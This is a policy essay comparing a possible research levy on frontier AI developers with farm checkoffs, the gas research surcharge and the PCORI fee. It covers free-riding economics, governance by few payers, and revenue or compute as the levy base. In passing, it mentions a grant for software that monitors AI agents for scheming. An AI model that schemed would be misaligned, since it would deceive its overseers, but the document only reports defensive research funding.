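# How a Research Levy on Frontier AI Developers Would Differ from Established Research Levies

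## How research levies work, and what has been proposed for AI

A research levy is a compulsory charge on an industry whose proceeds the law reserves for research. Australian rice growers pay one on every tonne they deliver for processing, American soybean farmers pay one on every sale, and American health insurers pay one for every person they cover. Such a charge is usually meant to prevent free-riding, which means benefiting from research that others pay for. Knowledge of a better growing method soon spreads through the trade, so without a levy each farm has reason to wait for its neighbours to pay for the research.

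The same reasoning might apply to artificial intelligence. A few companies, the frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, and includes testing them for dangerous abilities. It often produces results that all the developers can use. A law could make them fund this research jointly, as farmers fund theirs. But frontier developers are few, sell worldwide and grow very fast, and the older levies developed in industries with none of those features.

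### The parts of a levy

A levy's payers are the people or firms the law charges, though somebody else often hands the money over. Under the federal soybean rules (eCFR, *§ 1220.223 Assessments*), the first purchaser collects the charge from the farmer and sends it to a national or state board. The *Guide to agricultural levy proposals* (Australian Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry, 2026) advises industries to collect at a narrow point in the supply chain, such as an abattoir or a mill, because fewer collection points make a levy cheaper to run.

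A levy can be charged on tonnes, cattle, sales revenue or insured people. The rate is either a fixed sum per unit or a percentage of value, and that choice determines who bears the risk of price changes. A charge per tonne raises the same amount at high and low prices, but inflation erodes it unless the rate is raised regularly. Revenue from a percentage charge rises and falls with the market. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) reports that the soybean charge, which is a percentage, raised $150.5 million in 2023 and $124.9 million in 2024, a fall of 17 percent with no change in the rate.

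The Australian guide also shows how an industry can arrive at a rate. Suppose that growers want $100,000 a year for research and $20,000 for residue testing, that collection costs $12,000, and that the industry produces a million kilograms. The rate is then

(100,000 + 20,000 + 12,000) / 1,000,000 = $0.132 per kilogram.

The levy rate is calculated from how much money is needed, but once the rate is law, the revenue depends on the size of the harvest. If production doubles, so does the research budget, whether or not researchers have a use for the extra money.

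The earmark is the legal rule that reserves the proceeds for one purpose. Australian levies can have up to five components (research, marketing, two kinds of biosecurity work and residue testing), and the recipients must spend each component on its own purpose and none of it on farm politics. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that without an earmark the money can be spent on anything, which also leaves the legislature free to adjust spending as needs change.

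The last element is the governing body, which decides what research to fund. In most farm levies, the payers have a large say in this body. USDA's *Research & Promotion Programs* (2024) describes boards whose members the industry nominates and the Secretary of Agriculture appoints. In Australia, fifteen research and development corporations do the equivalent work. Five are statutory bodies and ten are industry-owned companies.

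Three other kinds of payment resemble a research levy. A general tax, such as corporate income tax, goes to the treasury and is not set aside for a particular use. A regulator's fee pays for supervising those who pay it. Tobacco companies in the United States help fund their own regulation this way, and the European Union charges the largest online platforms for the cost of supervising them. Many such charges are cost-recovery fees, which are set by dividing a fixed budget among the payers. A voluntary fund may support the same research as a levy, but any contributor can stop paying.

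In American farming, these levy programmes are called "checkoffs". According to GAO's *Got Agricultural Research and Promotion Programs* (2018), the name dates from a time when farmers ticked a box on a form to show that they were willing to take part. Participation is now mandatory. The boards receive no federal appropriation and repay the government for the cost of overseeing them, so a small part of each levy pays for regulation.

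### Four precedents

The four schemes in the table cover the main variants. The Gas Research Institute, an American non-profit, was funded from the late 1970s until 2004 by a surcharge that interstate pipelines collected on the gas they carried. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI) compares medical treatments to find which work best for which patients, and is funded partly by a fee on health insurance. The table uses soybeans as its example of a checkoff; USDA oversees 22 checkoff boards.

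| Levy | Payers | Base | Rate | Who governs | Do payers benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian rural research levies | Tens of thousands of farming, fishing and forestry businesses | Quantity or value of more than 70 products | Varies; rice growers pay A$5.94 a tonne for research | 15 research corporations | Yes |
| US checkoffs (soybeans) | 413,358 producers | Net market price | 0.5% | Board of industry nominees whom the Secretary of Agriculture appoints | Yes |
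| Gas Research Institute surcharge (ended 2004) | Interstate pipelines, which passed the cost to gas customers | Mainly gas volumes | Reset as the approved budget changed | Industry-led board; federal energy regulator approved the budget | Partly, through better and safer gas equipment |
| PCORI fee | Thousands of health insurers and self-insuring employers | Average number of people covered | $3.84 per person | Board of patients, clinicians, insurers and others | Indirectly |

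The Australian system is the largest group of levies discussed here. The department counts more than 110 of them in *Modernising the agricultural levies legislation*, and the rice rate comes from its *Rice levy* paper. Together the levies raise around A$600 million a year for research, marketing and biosecurity, according to a department notice that the trade body Freight & Trade Alliance republished. The government also matches most of the corporations' research spending, up to a legal limit. The American checkoff statutes cover advertising and market development as well as research, so the checkoffs' record is only partly evidence about paying for science.

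Except for the gas surcharge, which pipelines collected, these schemes have a great many payers. Soybean receipts in 2024 averaged about $300 per producer, so no single farmer can cut off the programme's funding or control it. Large numbers also make a vote meaningful, whereas a ballot among five or six payers would be closer to a negotiation. *Soybean Promotion, Research, and Information Program* (Federal Register, 2024) reports that soybean farmers approved their levy in 1994 by 46,060 votes to 39,546. Every five years they may petition for another referendum. A new vote in 2024 needed 41,336 valid requests, and there were 207 (Federal Register, 2024). Farmers may be content with the levy or merely indifferent to a small deduction, but it has lasted.

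Established research levies have bases that are easy to measure and sit inside one country. Australian mills weigh the rice they receive. Imports need extra treatment, but customs officers can count them too. *What is the Cattlemen's Beef Board* says that the board collects $1 a head on cattle sold in the United States and the equivalent on imported cattle and beef. The insurance fee covers only people who live in the United States, and the IRS's *Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund fee (IRC 4375, 4376, and 4377)* gives insurers a choice of four methods for counting them. An AI model, by contrast, can run in one country and serve customers in many others, and the developer's accounts may be the only record of who used it.

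These levies grow slowly. The insurance fee is the most instructive example because its rate rises automatically with projected national health spending per person, according to the IRS's *2025 45 IRB* (2025). The rate was $1.00 in the first year and $2.00 in the second. The latest published rate, for plan years that end before October 2026, is $3.84. The rate has therefore risen by an average of between 5 and 6 percent a year since the second year, which a research institute can plan around. None of the four schemes had payers whose revenue multiplied within a year.

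Under established levies, money is also enough to get the research done. A levy board can pay a university to breed a more resistant soybean, and the university can obtain land, seed and staff without any farmer's permission. Much AI safety research, however, needs access to models that the levy payers own and keep on their own computers, and a grant does not include that access.

The precedents differ on who is meant to benefit. The Australian department requires an industry that proposes a new levy to show market failure, meaning that a business cannot keep the benefits of its own investment to itself. For example, it says that about 76 percent of broadacre farms (those with large-scale crops or grazing) turn over less than A$1 million a year and can do little research individually. The levy is justified by its benefit to the payers, who vote on it. Congress, by contrast, imposed the insurance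 fee to fund research that serves patients, clinicians and policymakers, and insurers gain mainly as purchasers of care. The insurance fee is therefore the closer precedent for AI safety, where the people whom research would protect are mostly not shareholders or customers of the developers.

### The prospective payers

New York and California law set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 arithmetic operations during training. Very few companies train models at that scale. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, names OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as the leading AI companies. A list of American levy payers would also have to include Google, which trains its Gemini models within the Alphabet group, and Meta, which trains models alongside its social networks. Microsoft and Amazon also train models, but they matter more as sellers of computing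 power and as investors in other developers. Chinese candidates include DeepSeek and Alibaba.

OpenAI and Anthropic sell little except AI. The other American developers belong to larger groups. xAI is part of SpaceX, a rocket and satellite company, and the models at Alphabet and Meta support advertising businesses that existed long before them. In such groups, it is hard to tell how much revenue comes from the frontier model.

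Profit would be a poor base for a levy on either specialist AI developers or large technology groups. Ramzanali writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia (which makes most of the chips) do make profits, but together they received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025.

### Proposals to tax AI

Juliette Faivre and Sarah Cen of Carnegie Mellon University distinguish three purposes a tax on AI can serve, and these are a good way to classify the current proposals.

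A corrective tax puts a price on a harmful activity. The company may then do less of it, switch to something less harmful, or raise its prices so that customers use less. Ideally the rate equals the harm that one more unit of the activity causes to outsiders. A redistributive tax takes money from those who gain from AI and gives it to those who lose, so its base should be where the gains collect, such as profits or revenue. A tax for regulatory capacity pays for the public bodies that oversee AI. Its base can be an indicator of how much oversight a company needs. Faivre and Cen suggest, for example, the computing power used in frontier training. The rate only needs to be high enough to fund the oversight.

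Proposals in Congress mostly aim to redistribute AI wealth. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill that would require AI companies to make a one-time transfer of 50 percent of their stock to a public fund. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* reports that the bill would apply to leading AI firms with at least $200 million in annual revenue, that the fund would hold about $7 trillion, and that an annual dividend would pay each American more than $1,000. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, names only OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as targets. The difference matters for Alphabet and Meta, which the first description could cover and the second leaves out. The bill would also require companies to split their AI business from the rest, which is one drastic way to solve the problem of measuring AI inside a larger group.

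Representative Greg Casar's bill, which Osmonbekov also describes, looks more like a conventional levy. Major AI companies would pay an excise on either the value of the tokens their models process (the small units of data that make up a model's input and output) or their revenue from AI services, whichever tax is larger. The rates would be 2 percent of token value and 3 percent of revenue while unemployment is at or below 5 percent, and would rise as unemployment rises above that level. Taxable revenue would include certain transactions with affiliated companies, so a corporate group could not avoid the tax simply by selling to itself. The money would create jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, and child and elder care. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond when *Fortune* asked whether they supported the proposed taxes.

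Other senators would combine help for workers with charges on data centres. Ron Wyden wants a new excise tax, with part of the revenue going to displaced workers, and Elizabeth Warren wants a tax that depends partly on energy use. Mark Kelly has proposed a fund, to which technology firms would contribute, for workers, infrastructure and environmental repair. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what Faivre and Cen believe to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. The chief executives of AI developers also discuss tax mainly as a way to share gains. Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed a fund to distribute those gains, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written about redistribution if AI displaces workers.

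Ramzanali's 34 options cover a wide range of tax bases. Ten apply to data centres, ten to AI companies and their products, and the rest to chips, data, automation and the general tax system. Several, particularly the revenue tax and the token tax, could serve as the base of a research levy. But he classes the options by what they tax, and he doesn't list research as the use of the money in any of the headings.

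Faivre and Cen come closest to arguing for funding safety work. They note that Congress appropriated at least $55 million for AI research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the 2026 fiscal year, including up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main office for testing advanced models. The soybean checkoff raised more than twice that $55 million in 2024. Annual appropriations can also change with political priorities, and Faivre and Cen want steadier funding from the sector that creates the need. They would spend it on standards, incident reporting, audits and tools for evaluating models, and they also mention public research infrastructure. Some of that is safety research by any reasonable definition, but most of it is supervision, and a regulator with a fixed budget and a statutory deadline will tend to put supervision ahead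 of open-ended research.

Their treatment of catastrophic risk also implies a reason to prefer a research levy to a corrective tax. They class the risk as a possible external harm, one that falls on people outside the company and its customers, and concede that its probability and size are speculative. Nobody can therefore set a corrective tax rate with any confidence. Setting a levy requires an estimate of what useful research would cost, which is also uncertain, but much less so.

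As of October 2026, no known statute or bill anywhere charges AI developers and reserves the money for safety research. New York's assessment on large frontier developers pays for state oversight, and the economist Charles Jones has only raised the question of whether to tax GPUs, the chips that train AI models, to fund safety research. Casar's excise already has most of what a research levy needs, with a defined base, percentage rates and a stated use for the money. To turn it into a research levy, Congress would have to change that use and create a body qualified to choose which research to fund.

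## A handful of payers and benefits that fall on outsiders

The usual argument for a research levy rests on the gap between what one producer gains from research and what the whole industry gains. In *Levy-funded research choices by producers and society*, Alston, Freebairn and James (2004) describe Australia's research corporations as a way to close that gap. Whether the same argument applies to AI developers depends on how many would pay and who would benefit.

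Suppose that an extra dollar of research returns b dollars to each payer and e dollars, in total, to everyone else. With n payers:

- One payer will fund the research alone if b > 1.
- The industry gains from a levy if n × b > 1.
- Society gains if n × b + e > 1.

If 10,000 growers each get back a twentieth of a cent for every dollar spent on research, then b = 0.0005 and n × b = 5. No grower will pay alone, because a $1,000 experiment would bring him only 50 cents. But a levy that funds a $1 million programme costs each grower $100 and returns $500. The growers all gain even if outsiders get nothing, and the law makes them do what they would choose to do if they could rely on each other to pay.

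With five developers, b = 0.1 and e = 10, a $100 million programme costs each company $20 million and returns it $10 million, while the rest of the world gains $1 billion. Each dollar returns $10.50 to society as a whole, but the developers lose half their money. They would vote against the levy, and no appeal to their common interest would change that. The justification has to be that their products expose other people to harm, and that they should pay towards reducing it.

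If b is 0.4 instead, the same programme returns $40 million to each company for its $20 million. No company would fund the whole programme alone, but the five might not need a law either. Three of them could split the cost at $33 million each and still come out ahead, but two could not. An agreement among exactly three would therefore be fairly stable, because each member would know that leaving would end the programme. The other two companies would benefit without paying. Among the growers, an agreement would need at least 2,001 members to pay off for them, which is too many to organise informally.

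All these numbers are invented. The economics of farm levies helps somewhat in judging which set is closest to the truth for AI, because it shows which conditions must hold for the payers' interests to match the public's.

In the simplest version of Alston and colleagues' model, research cuts the cost of every tonne by the same amount. A levy of that amount per tonne would exactly reverse the effect on prices and quantities. Producers therefore carry the same share of the levy as they receive of the benefit, namely

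η / (η + ε),

where η measures how strongly demand responds to price and ε how strongly supply does. If demand responds three times as strongly as supply, producers bear three quarters of the cost and get three quarters of the gain, and consumers take the remaining quarter of each. Producers who look only to their own profit will then choose the research budget that is best for the country. If research mainly cuts the cost of the most expensive production, producers get less than their share of the benefit and will fund too little. A matching government grant can then be justified.

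Alston and colleagues assume that no firm has market power and that production neither harms nor benefits outsiders. Both assumptions are reasonable for rice but doubtful for frontier AI. Rice consumers who benefit from research pay part of the levy through the price, but a victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have bought anything from the developer. Even in farming, payers and beneficiaries don't match exactly. Farm Foundation describes a study of Australian wine in which overseas consumers' share of the benefits of research was larger than their share of the costs, while the reverse was true for the Australian government.

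If b = 0.1, a government match at Australia's usual rate of one dollar per levy dollar would double the research that each company's money bought, but the five companies would only break even. Taxpayers would then pay half the cost of reducing a risk that the companies create.

A sum above 1 also doesn't guarantee that an industry will fund enough research. In *Producer-Funded R&D for Prairie Agriculture*, Campbell, Jalili and Vercammen (2007) judged that Canadian prairie farmers were funding too little research even for their own interests, although expected returns were high and matching grants were fairly plentiful.

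### Which numbers fit safety research

One reason to expect a substantial b is that an accident at one developer can hurt the others. It could bring new restrictions on all of them and put off customers who do not distinguish between models. But rivals might also pick up customers from the company at fault, so each rival could gain or lose overall.

Most of the damage from the largest accidents would fall on outsiders. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that no AI company could pay for a sufficiently large catastrophe. For comparison, he gives an estimate of $16 trillion for the cost of the COVID-19 pandemic to the United States. Once a company's assets are gone, further damage costs it nothing, so research that prevents such damage adds a great deal to e and very little to b. Friedman also describes a race in which a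 company risks losing ground to the others if it moves computing power and staff from capabilities to safety. A levy on all of them would reduce this problem, but they could still lose ground to competitors it didn't cover.

Some safety findings help sales. When OpenAI and Microsoft joined a government research fund in February 2026, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology argued that progress on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) would raise confidence and so support adoption. This is plausible, because a company that gives an AI agent access to its accounts wants to know that the agent will follow instructions. But a developer that finds a way to ensure this can often keep the method secret and earn back the whole cost, in which case its b exceeds 1 and no levy is needed. If the method is public, every rival has it and nobody can charge extra for it. Sales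 that one developer takes from another cancel out when the b's are added up, so only growth in the total market counts for the industry.

Other findings hurt a developer that pays the levy. The Virology Capabilities Test uses 322 questions about practical problems in virus research to measure whether a model gives useful help with laboratory troubleshooting. A developer whose model scores high may have to add safeguards or delay a release. Suppose each dollar spent on a project returns $0.10 to each of four developers and costs the fifth $0.60. The industry loses $0.20 overall, but if outsiders gain $10 (e = 10), society still gains $9.80. Such projects may be among the most valuable to outsiders, and a developer that would lose from them has a direct reason to oppose them.

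Nobody has measured b or e for AI safety research, and both must vary a lot from project to project. But there is reason to think a levy would mostly fund research with a low b. Developers already have an incentive to do research that repays them individually, and they can pool money for research that repays a few of them together. That leaves research that helps outsiders and does little for developers, or harms them. If so, b = 0.1 is a better guide than b = 0.4 to what a levy would add, and its supporters cannot honestly present it to developers as a service.

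### What small groups do without a law

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups can sometimes provide themselves with things that large groups cannot. He distinguished groups in which one member gains enough to pay for everything, groups in which no member gains that much but the others would notice if one stopped paying, and groups so large that nobody's contribution is noticeable. Five developers with b = 0.4 belong to the second kind, for which Olson thought the outcome was indeterminate. Each might pay for fear that the arrangement would otherwise collapse, or might stop paying in the hope that it would survive. Olson also expected small groups to provide too little, because each member weighs the full cost of an extra dollar against only its own part of the benefit. He expected the largest member to pay more than its share.

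In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, Oliver and Marwell (1988) showed that Olson's conclusion about size depends on what the group wants to buy. If the cost rises with the number of users, as with shared computer terminals, each person's benefit from a contribution shrinks as the group grows. But a bridge costs the same however many people cross it. A potential contributor then has no reason to care how many others will benefit, and a larger group is more likely to contain somebody willing to pay. If one person in a hundred would pay the full price, a group of ten has about a 10 percent chance of including such a person, a group of a hundred has about a 60 percent chance, and a group of a thousand is almost certain to include one.

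Research results are like the bridge. A test for dangerous abilities costs no more to write if fifty developers use it than if five do. By Oliver and Marwell's argument, then, growers don't pay alone because a research programme costs too much relative to any one farm's gain, not because of their number as such. Frontier developers do not have that problem, since any of them could afford a large programme. Unequal groups should also find it easier to act, because a few rich or keen members can cover the cost. In Oliver and Marwell's example, a $125 purchase needs 25 contributors if everyone will give $5, but only 15 in a group of a hundred whose willingness to pay is uneven and skewed. The developers are certainly unequal, so if they still provide little, the most likely explanation is that they expect little in return.

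The developers' joint contribution is the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced with several philanthropists in October 2023 through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), the initial commitments came to more than $10 million, and the founders expected other partners to add to them. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) put the whole initiative at $12 million. The first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the second round, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients, whom the Forum chose from over 100 proposals.

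The grants have produced usable work. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, wrote the virology test with money from the fund, and Nemesys Insights built a set of about 1,000 prompts for testing whether models help with bacterial weapons. Recipients in the second round included Apollo Research, for software that monitors AI agents for signs of scheming, and the University of Illinois, for tests of the cybersecurity risks of agents that operate computers. At least at first, the fund supported research only on models that companies had already deployed, according to its notice of the first grants, *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. This excluded research before release, when a bad result would be most useful.

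After two rounds, less than $3 million can remain. The Forum reserves it for narrowly scoped projects on urgent bottlenecks, according to its *AI Safety Fund* page. Amazon and Meta have joined the Forum since it was founded, but the annual report does not list either among the fund's supporters, and xAI has no seat on the Forum's board. This is roughly what one would expect if some companies find the pool worth joining and others can benefit without paying. The fund alone does not show that b is high enough for self-organisation, because companies may have contributed for the sake of their reputation and part of the money was philanthropic.

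The Alignment Project, a funding pool run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, had £27 million for some 60 projects by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. OpenAI said its money would not influence which projects the institute selected, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a larger and steadier industry pool for a narrower purpose. Its AI Assessment Fund would pay outside assessors to examine models. Companies might contribute 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. At mid-2025 levels, that spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion among the leading companies, so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million a year. One year's payment from the smallest of these contributors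 would nearly equal all the money the AI Safety Fund has ever had. Contributions would rise automatically as the companies invested more. The Frontier Model Forum would provide the first money, and an independent non-profit would run the fund.

The fund would choose and pay the assessor, instead of the company being assessed. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen as a warning, since the auditor earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and overlooked signs of fraud. They would also rotate assessors who work with a single company, and punish companies that retaliate against assessors who report interference. Assessors would no longer depend on any one client, but they would still depend on the handful of companies that pay into the fund. Because the proposed fund is voluntary, a company that disliked its assessments could stop contributing. A law could prevent that,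 but the money would still go to assessments of existing models, which are only part of safety research.

### Votes, seats and dependence on one payer

Farm levies give control to the payers because the payers fund the research and are meant to benefit from it. In the soybean referendum, more than 3,000 farmers would have had to change sides to defeat the levy. If five developers voted three to two, one company could reverse the result by switching sides. Weighting votes by payment would concentrate control further, since two large companies might then outvote everyone else.

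The b and e model also predicts how the companies would vote. In Australia, industry bodies negotiate the levy rate with the government, and Alston and colleagues model them as seeking the rate that serves producers best. Developers who chose a rate this way would ignore the benefit to everyone else. If five developers each got back 10 cents for every dollar spent on research, they would choose a rate of zero, because their combined return would be only 50 cents. If each got back 40 cents, they would support some research, but returns would fall as the budget grew and the best projects were used up. They would want to stop once their combined return on the next dollar fell to a dollar.

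Giving AI developers seats on the board would create a different problem. Soybean farmers on a levy board help to choose research about a plant, whereas AI developers would help to choose research about their own products and conduct. Even rival developers would share an interest in avoiding projects that could embarrass them, and the board could favor safer projects without anyone falsifying a result.

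The AI Safety Fund shows how easily control can move towards the payers. At first the Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, awarded the money with help from an advisory committee. Mobile World Live's *Heavyweights eye bolstered AI security with safety fund* described the committee as a mix of outside experts, AI company representatives and grant specialists. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. Member fees pay for the Forum, and an operating board of member representatives oversees it, according to its *Our mission* page. The annual report names six board members, one each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. There is no evidence that any of them has blocked a grant. But the companies had chosen to use an independent administrator, and no law required them to replace it when it closed.

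A statute could keep the payers in a minority, as Congress did with the health insurers on PCORI's board, and exclude them from decisions on individual grants. It would be harder to do without their expertise. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis of OpenAI's proposals for federal law, notes that the US government lacks the model access, methods and talent that evaluation requires. She also warns that an agency that keeps updating its own standards is continuously open to influence from the most technically capable party before it. Even a levy board with no developers on it would face the same pressure whenever it asked a company whether a project was feasible. The board would need its own well-paid technical staff, and could reasonably spend some of the levy on them.

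Having so few payers also makes the income fragile. If five companies pay equal shares, losing one removes 20 percent of the money. If payments are proportional to revenue, losing the largest could remove much more. A company might drop out by no longer training models above the legal threshold, moving the taxable activity abroad or persuading a court that the levy does not apply to it. A soybean farmer's payment is too small to justify hiring a lawyer, but a developer billed $20 million a year could spend several million on a lawsuit and still save money in the first year if it won.

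If a company stops paying a percentage levy, the research budget falls. Under a cost-recovery fee, the budget stays the same and the other companies pay more. If one of five equal contributors to a $100 million programme leaves, each of the others pays $25 million instead of $20 million, which gives them a motive to sue too. A legislature could reduce this risk by making companies pay first and dispute the bill afterwards, and by letting the research body build up a reserve of one or two years' spending before it makes long commitments. Research teams particularly need the reserve because they cannot dismiss half their staff during an appeal and rehire them if the appeal fails.

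### What a short list of payers makes easier

A levy with few payers is cheap to bill and audit. In the Australian department's worked example, collection takes 9 percent of the money. A levy on five developers would need only five invoices. The collecting agency could spend $1 million a year auditing each company and use only 5 percent of a $100 million levy, while giving each company far more scrutiny than any rice mill gets. Evasion would also be hard to hide, since everyone would know which companies owed the levy. Khan similarly argues that, with roughly five frontier developers, government-run testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

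This is a good answer to worries about administration. It does not settle who should have control, but it suggests that a government could afford to run the research body itself and would have little need for the industry machinery that farm levies use to reach thousands of businesses.

Members of a small group can also monitor one another, and Friedman's proposal for shared liability depends on this. If one frontier company caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the others would have to cover the rest. He bases the idea on the state associations that pay the claims of failed insurers. Each company's share would depend on its riskiness. A formula might estimate this from factors such as compute (the computing power it uses) and AI revenue, much as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation calculates what banks owe for deposit insurance. Friedman expects the companies to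 respond by monitoring one another, sharing alignment tools or setting up a mutual insurer. Many of the largest American law firms own such mutuals, even though they compete for clients and could buy commercial cover.

In the model, shared liability turns some of e into b. If five developers again start at b = 0.1 and e = 10, and the rule makes them responsible for $3 of the $10 in harm that each research dollar prevents, an equal split adds 0.6 to each company's return. Now b = 0.7, the industry's total is 3.5 and e is 7. Society's gain is still $10.50 per research dollar. The research used to lose the companies money even as a group, but now any two of them could fund it together at a profit.

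A levy pays for research but doesn't change a company's reasons for caution, since a careless developer and a careful one with the same revenue would pay the same. Liability changes those reasons but doesn't guarantee that any research gets done or that outsiders get to see it. A legislature could adopt both, and companies would then gain more from the research and have less reason to resist the levy. However, victims would still bear any damage that exceeded the developers' combined assets, and research into preventing that excess damage would return very little to the companies that paid for it.

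## What to charge: revenue, compute or model scale

If five developers split the cost of a research programme equally, a company with $1 billion in sales would pay as much as one with $50 billion, and a sixth developer would owe a full share as soon as the law covered it. A legislature that wants bigger companies to pay more must decide how to measure size, and companies rank quite differently on the obvious measures.

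A measure must be much more accurate to serve as a levy base than as a threshold. If a law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and a developer used 10^27, an estimate that is off by 50 percent still puts the developer above the threshold. But if the developer pays a fixed amount per operation, an estimate that is 50 percent too high makes the bill 50 percent too high.

Five tests help to choose between revenue, compute and model scale as the basis for the levy. An auditor should be able to check the figure, ideally against records that someone other than the payer keeps. Companies should find it hard to reduce the figure without reducing their actual business. The figure should bear some relation to risk, because the case for charging developers rests on the harm their models could do to outsiders. It should be stable enough for a research body to plan ahead. The levy should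 not make safety research more expensive.

Faivre and Cen set two of these conditions for any AI tax: the authorities must be able to verify the base, and the base must fit the tax's purpose. For a corrective tax, they add that the payer must be able to reduce the base, since otherwise the tax cannot change behaviour. A research levy is meant to raise money, so the less a company can reduce the base, the better. The base can also be less closely linked to risk than in a corrective tax, although a levy that charged the most dangerous developer nothing would be hard to defend.

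### Revenue

Revenue is the easiest base to check. Companies already record it, their auditors examine it, and tax authorities hold earlier filings for comparison. A developer that is raising money also wants to show investors high sales, which limits how far it can understate them to a levy board. For OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell little except AI, almost all revenue would count.

AI revenue is harder to measure at Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Google sells Gemini by subscription and through its cloud business, but it also uses the models in its search engine, which makes money from advertising. Advertisers' invoices don't show how much of each payment is due to the model that helped answer a search.

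The crudest solution is to count all of a group's revenue. Moving sales between subsidiaries then wouldn't reduce the levy, but SpaceX would have to pay towards AI research out of its revenue from satellite launches. If the law counts only AI revenue, companies have a reason to classify as much of their business as possible as something else. Faivre and Cen expect this kind of relabelling, and they also expect that a tax on everything an "AI firm" does would encourage firms to split into several specialised companies. The remedies they mention include separate reporting of AI profits and a rule requiring companies to keep their AI business in its own subsidiary. A legislature could adapt either remedy to a levy on revenue.

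A separate subsidiary would still have to charge the search business for using its models, and the group would choose the price. The public price list offers a check on that price. Suppose that a search engine processes 500 trillion tokens a year and that outside customers pay $1 per million. The internal use is then worth $500 million. The company would object, with some justification, that no customer of that size pays the list price. At a 75 percent discount, the use would be worth $125 million. A statute could fix the discount at a somewhat arbitrary number that is the same for every company.

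Faivre and Cen also suggest taxing a product as AI if the company markets it as AI. As a strict rule, this seems too easy to avoid, because a company that called its whole search engine AI-powered would soon stop doing so. It might work better as a presumption, where the company would have to prove that a product it advertises as AI should not count.

Sales through cloud companies raise a different accounting problem. Say a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a developer's model, and the cloud company keeps $20. If accounting rules treat the developer as the seller, it books $100 in revenue and a $20 cost (gross booking). If they treat the cloud company as the seller, the developer books only the $80 it receives (net booking). Two developers that each sell $10 billion this way could report $10 billion and $8 billion, and under a percentage levy the first would pay 25 percent more for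 the same business. Revenue could also be counted twice, because Google and Amazon train their own models and resell other developers' models. If Google reports the customer's $100 and the developer reports its $80, the levy applies to $180. The law can avoid both problems by counting only what the final customer pays and naming the company that owes the levy on it.

A revenue levy misses some models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer may earn nothing from it, while hosting companies that have never trained a model sell access to it. If the model turns out to be dangerous, its developer cannot recall it. Faivre and Cen point out that the harm from releasing a frontier model without safeguards is irreversible, and they prefer to tax harms of that kind close to production. They also mention that taxes targeting harm done for profit could exempt open-weight models.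 A revenue levy would in effect exempt them by default.

A company can also have a risky model and few sales because it is new, or because it keeps its best model for its own researchers. A revenue levy would collect nothing on that internal use. New York's legislators evidently thought a model could be dangerous before anyone bought it, because the state requires large developers to send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models.

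A levy on profit would collect nothing from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as long as they remain unprofitable, though it might seem fairer than a levy on revenue because profit reflects ability to pay. It would also let developers reduce their levy by spending more. If one developer had revenue of $30 billion and costs of $35 billion, mostly for training larger models, and another had revenue of $10 billion and costs of $8 billion, the smaller one would pay the whole levy. Under ordinary tax rules, the larger one could also deduct its past losses from later profits, and so pay little for some years after it became profitable.

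Faivre and Cen suggest taxing exceptional profits in response to the risks of very large models, because such taxes reach the firms that gain most. That may suit redistribution, which can wait until there are gains to share, but safety research needs funding before then. The European Union's supervisory fee for large platforms has a similar problem, because its cap is linked to profit and a platform with little profit therefore pays little.

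### Compute

Compute is closer to what regulators worry about, since models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. A levy on compute could apply when a developer trains a model, when customers use the model (inference), or when someone buys the chips.

New York's definition of training compute covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. It does not mention failed runs and small experiments, which also use compute and from which the developer may learn just as much. Better models also don't always take more compute to train. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, found that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model. A charge on training compute would therefore probably have been lower for GPT-5, even though it is more capable.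 Epoch could not be certain because OpenAI had not published the figures, and there are no public estimates for the closed models of 2026.

An auditor with legal powers could work from company records instead of guessing. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which argues for taxing tokens, notes that the large cloud companies already record how much compute their customers use and whether it goes on training or inference. But Google, Meta and xAI run their own data centres, so only they have complete records of what they use. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on purchases of computing time would push other large firms to avoid it by building data centres instead of renting them. The law could also tax internal use, but it would then have to charge a fixed sum per unit, because without a sale there is no price to take a percentage of.

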